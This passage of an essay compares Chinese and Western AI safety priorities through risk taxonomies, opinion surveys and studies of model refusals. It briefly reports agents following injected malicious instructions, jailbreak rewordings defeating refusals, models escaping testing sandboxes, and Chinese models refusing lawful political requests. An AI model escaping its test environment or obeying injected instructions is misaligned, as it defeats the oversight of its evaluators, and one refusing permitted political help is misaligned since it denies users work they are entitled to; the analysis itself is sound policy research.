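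Some researchers want limits that other countries can verify. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips used for large training runs would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training and check that the result matched the snapshot. They would also track chip sales, so that nobody could hide a large cluster.

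One objection to such schemes, from Tang's interview, is that AI lacks an "anchor point" for governance, because algorithms, data, models and computing power are harder to observe than trade or climate change. He is right about models, which fit on a few disks, but less convincing about computing power, since a cluster of 10,000 chips needs a building and a lot of electricity. Counting chips still becomes less useful once someone has published a dangerous model, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the model.

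Verified limits would also conflict with both governments' priorities, because China and the United States would each have to let foreign inspectors into their computing centres. A cap on training at today's level would keep poorer countries behind, contrary to the right to development. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar objection by promising help with peaceful technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. But it also let five countries keep theirs, and a similar exemption would be hard to reconcile with Xue's demand for equal participation.

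Agreement on tests is more realistic. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* argues for cooperation based on science and common standards. Chinese and Western specialists could share tests of whether agents obey a stop command, and publish the methods without revealing any weights. Poorer countries could use these tests too, which would narrow the capability gap a little. Scientists from both sides, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for red lines that others can verify.

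Open releases would be a good place to begin, because the risks from a published model immediately extend to every country. If China keeps its proposed licensing step for new open-source releases, it could grant the automatic licence only to models that pass tests for hacking and biological weapons risks. The United States would need a matching rule for its own open models, which its present policy doesn't provide. Without one, Chinese developers could fairly complain that they had to wait while their American competitors published.

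## Checking claims that Chinese and Western priorities differ

China and the West would find it easier to agree on shared tests for dangerous models if they feared the same things. A common claim is that their fears differ, with China concerned about what chatbots write and the West about whether AI could kill people on a large scale.

To test the claim that China cares more than the West about controlling content and less about catastrophic risk, we need to define "cares about" in measurable terms. If the claim is true, we would expect Chinese rules to name content risks but not catastrophic ones, Chinese people to worry less than Westerners about extreme risk, and Chinese models to refuse political requests but readily help with dangerous ones. Researchers have gathered some evidence on each prediction, though they were usually studying a slightly different question.

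### Counting the risks in official texts

In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to count the risks that governments and companies name. They read eight government texts (five from China, two from the EU and one from the United States) and 16 policies from nine AI developers line by line. They found 314 separate risks and grouped them into 45 broader categories.

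The EU and Chinese texts each named 23 of the 45 categories. The American text, President Biden's 2023 executive order, named 20, although the paper gives 16 elsewhere. The researchers say seven categories are common to all three governments but list ten, including privacy violations, discrimination, automated decisions and systems that operate unsafely without a human. Only the Chinese texts named disruption of social order, and only the American one named harm to workers. These results don't look like a split between concern about content and concern about catastrophe.

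The method could hardly have detected a difference in priorities, though. Zeng and colleagues left out the company frameworks in which American developers discuss biological weapons and runaway models, because those texts guide release decisions and don't prohibit particular uses. The method also counts a category the same whether a government gives it half a sentence or a whole chapter. Only seven of the EU's 23 categories came with mandatory requirements in the AI Act.

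The figure of 314 risks also depends on how the researchers counted them. They produced 72 by combining privacy violations with types of sensitive data, and 60 by combining discriminatory acts with protected characteristics. Those 132 combinations make up 42 per cent of the total, so a shorter list of protected characteristics would have removed dozens of risks even if every government's position had stayed the same.

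In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents by what they meant as well as by the labels they used. They read the documents in the original languages, marked 430 passages and graded the overlap on each risk as strong, moderate or weak. They rated the overlap strong on transparency and reliability and weak on privacy.

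The researchers found moderate overlap between Chinese and American documents on dangerous capabilities. Both sets discuss chemical and biological weapons, though the American documents do so more often. The researchers also found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more in the American ones.

They also noticed a difference in how testers classify the danger. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much AI adds to what a person could already do with the internet. Even when both governments fear the same attack, a Chinese tester would therefore fail a model for writing a forbidden recipe, while an American tester would check whether the recipe helped.

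The sources behind these grades are badly matched, so the study largely compares Chinese companies with a former US administration. Companies supplied 48 per cent of the Chinese passages but 12 per cent of the American ones, while 85 per cent of the American passages came from the executive branch, with Biden's order a major source. The researchers also collected their documents in April 2024, five months before China's official safety framework first described loss of control and nine months before President Trump revoked Biden's order.

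*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reports a later count, with 138 mentions of binding legislation in Chinese documents and ten of limited self-regulation. This count has a different problem, which is that it shows how China regulates but not which risks it fears most. A longer document will also tend to contain more mentions, whatever its author's priorities.

Counting within a single important text can be more informative. In the Chinese chatbot standard, only eight of the 31 risks concern the core socialist values, so at most about a quarter of China's best-known content list is political. Much of the rest would look ordinary to EU regulators. But the list omits loss of control, which supports the claim that priorities differ, though only for this one text.

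### What surveys have asked

Good survey evidence on extreme risk comes mostly from the West. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares surveys that asked about the same statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to mention pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70 per cent agreed. The poll was conducted for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter AI rules. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed.

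The same wording therefore produced a 30-point gap within one country. Anyone comparing American voters with students in Beijing could easily mistake a difference between voters and students for a difference between countries. Respondents can also want governments both to prevent extinction and to remove fake videos, so even a perfectly matched Chinese poll with this wording wouldn't show which mattered more to them.

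*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed the public in China and other countries about their support for national or international rules, and for rules that favour safety or innovation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK favoured international regulation. Across the survey, people who saw AI as riskier leaned more towards safety.

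But people who want national rules could fear either censorship failures or human extinction. "Safety" is ambiguous too, particularly if a Chinese questionnaire translates it as *anquan*, which also means "security". A respondent who chose it might have been thinking of a model escaping human control, a stolen bank password or foreign propaganda.

Chinese people seem more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of Americans thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. The question also concerns products people already use, and respondents who like those products may still fear future AI.

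Few expert surveys separate Chinese from Western respondents. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that Asian respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for North Americans. If anything, the shorter forecast gave Asian researchers reason to worry sooner. But the Asian category is broader than China, and opinions from 2016 don't reliably describe experts who have since seen ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

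Grace's team later asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences, but its headline figures don't show Chinese respondents separately, and its sampling method missed experts who publish only in Chinese. The survey evidence therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim about catastrophe.

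### What models refuse

Tests of models give much clearer results, at least on politics. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false, including one that described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

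The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test from before the 2023 generative AI measures took effect, refused least often. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but one early model isn't enough to prove it, and Pan and Xu make no causal claim. They declare shareholdings in American technology companies. They wrote the questions in June 2023, before several of today's leading Chinese models existed.

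All their questions were about China, so they couldn't show whether Chinese models avoid politics in general. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused the requests in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
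|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but recommended official channels when researchers changed the city to a Chinese one.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that would mobilise people, even in support of the government. They refused 54 per cent of pro-government requests of this kind, compared with 24 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. This closely matches the Chinese filing rule, which applies to services with "social mobilisation capacity", though the experiment can't show that the rule caused the behaviour.

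The broader claim that Chinese models are stricter about politics than about other harms held up much less well. Liu and colleagues compared 58 political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The extra strictness of the four Chinese models relative to the other four was 18.4 percentage points greater for the political requests. But about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a gap at least that large. When the researchers removed two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to minus 0.9 points.

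The difference between Chinese and American models is also less clear than these comparisons suggest. The American models refused more often when a request concerned China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often when prompted in Chinese. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. Some Chinese state influence thus reaches American models through their training data, without any regulation or filtering.

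Test results also depend on who decides what a good answer is. *Adversarial Alignment* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Minzu University of China, scored answers on sovereignty, religion and similar subjects by how far they agreed with China's "mainstream values". Full agreement earned 5 points, a neutral answer 3 and an evasive one 0. An American evaluator might well prefer the neutral answer. In Chinese, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B averaged 4.40. The study used a smaller Qwen model to mark the answers, so the judge came from the same family as the best-scoring commercial model.

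Counting refusals misses some differences in how models treat governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in how often models refused to give opinions on permissive and restrictive governments. But the opinions they gave were more likely to support permissive governments and to discourage protest against restrictive ones. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and receives funding from Meta, which makes its own AI models.

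Refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether models would help with political influence operations, and found that Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. The researchers then tested factual claims critical of China, 50 in all, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They concluded that censorship explained part of the two Chinese developers' results. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied more often with requests involving these claims (83 per cent) than with those involving harmless ones (70 per cent).

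The main government evidence on dangerous requests is the American jailbreak test in which DeepSeek's model did far worse than its American rivals. The same evaluators reported that agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The evaluators work for a department that promotes American industry, and they tested models from only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

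Britain's AI Security Institute has a smaller commercial stake, although it depends on developers, many of them American, for early access to models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the institute's testing sandbox, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test a month earlier, so this kind of failure isn't unique to Chinese models.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the Chinese models' political refusals by rewording the requests, and overcame 74.5 per cent of the refusals in English. Since the political safeguards were weak too, weak safeguards on weapons don't show that Chinese developers neglect weapons in favour of policing political speech. Poor resistance to jailbreaks could just as well reflect smaller safety teams or hurried releases.

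### Four errors and how to spot them

A draft law written by scholars is easy to mistake for a government bill because it has numbered articles, definitions and fines, but it lacks an issuing authority, a document number and an effective date. Siddiqui and colleagues knowingly included two such drafts, and their evidence of Chinese interest in a central AI regulator comes largely from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft. Without these drafts, their findings on institutions would be weaker, but their finding on dangerous capabilities would hardly change because it relies on standards bodies and companies.

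A more serious error is to compare Chinese statutes with Western research papers. It is usually visible in the footnotes, which cite ministries for China and preprints for the West. Comparing Article 4 of China's generative AI measures with a Californian paper on human extinction makes China look concerned with content. Comparing Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines for dangerous models with Trump's order that federal agencies buy ideologically neutral AI would give the opposite impression, that China worries about catastrophe and the United States about speech.

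Readers who depend on translations see only what translators thought their audience wanted, so a bibliography in which every Chinese source has a published English version is a warning sign. Jia and colleagues' study grading AI risks is a useful corrective because the full article is in Chinese. They sorted their cases into nine classes, including false answers, bias, privacy leaks, poisoned training data and stolen information, and none of the nine is political content. Only 27 per cent of the cases were Chinese, while 40 per cent were American, and the researchers also drew on Zeng's work. One engineering paper can't represent a country, but a survey limited to translated regulations would leave it out.

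Tests of models can have the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded political questions without openly refusing in 2 per cent of their answers in English and 23 per cent of those in Chinese. An evaluator who used only English prompts would miss most of this evasion.

The last error is to treat silence as agreement. Writers make it when they argue from what Chinese authors don't say, for example that no Chinese law professor objects to the political content rules. Direct survey questions have a similar weakness. Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues (2024) found that over 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. Support was between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

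Limits on what Chinese authors can publish vary by topic, so they don't make all Chinese writing on AI unreliable. Authors can discuss loss of control quite freely, especially since Xi Jinping has said that AI must remain under human control. Calling for an end to political filtering is much riskier. A lack of Chinese papers on human extinction would therefore be fairly good evidence of low interest in the subject, while a lack of papers against censorship shows very little about what authors think of it.

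### The claim after the corrections

With drafts removed and like compared with like, the claim fares differently at each level.

| What is compared | China | The EU and the United States | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | Detailed content duties; no general duty to look for catastrophic abilities | Duties on catastrophic risk in the EU and California; no general federal AI statute | Against the EU and California, largely; against the federal government, no |
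| Government policy | Weapons and loss of control in the official framework since 2024 | In Washington, a purchasing rule on ideological neutrality and a voluntary accord on company controls | No |
| Companies' rules for users | Bans on crime, privacy violations and harmful content, plus political bans | Similar bans without most of the political ones | Only for politics |
| Developers' limits on dangerous models | Shanghai AI Laboratory's voluntary framework | Published frameworks at the leading American companies | Partly |
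| Model behaviour | Many refusals about Chinese politics; weak resistance to jailbreaks at DeepSeek | Few such refusals; better resistance in the models tested | Partly |
| Opinion on extreme risk | No matching survey | Polls and expert surveys | Unknown |

The half of the claim about content is correct if "content" means Chinese politics. Chinese law explicitly bans some political content, and two independent tests found that models refuse requests for it. But Western institutions also care about content, since harassment and child sexual abuse material are among the categories that companies from all countries ban most often.

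The claim that the West focuses more on catastrophe holds only for binding law, and even there the difference is quite recent. Before the EU's duties on large models began to apply in August 2025, the main binding Western measure was the reporting duty under Biden's executive order, which lasted about 15 months.

The gap may reflect low concern, but it may also reflect China's existing institutions. When chatbots arrived, the Cyberspace Administration already had content rules, staff and years of experience with internet companies, so it could extend an existing system. No Chinese agency had comparable experience with models that escape from a test. The mandatory standard on agent safety, now being drafted, will help show which explanation is right. The claim that Chinese and Western priorities differ will lose much of its remaining support if the standard makes release depend on whether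 an agent obeys a stop command and stays inside its test environment, but will be much stronger if the standard becomes another list of forbidden answers.
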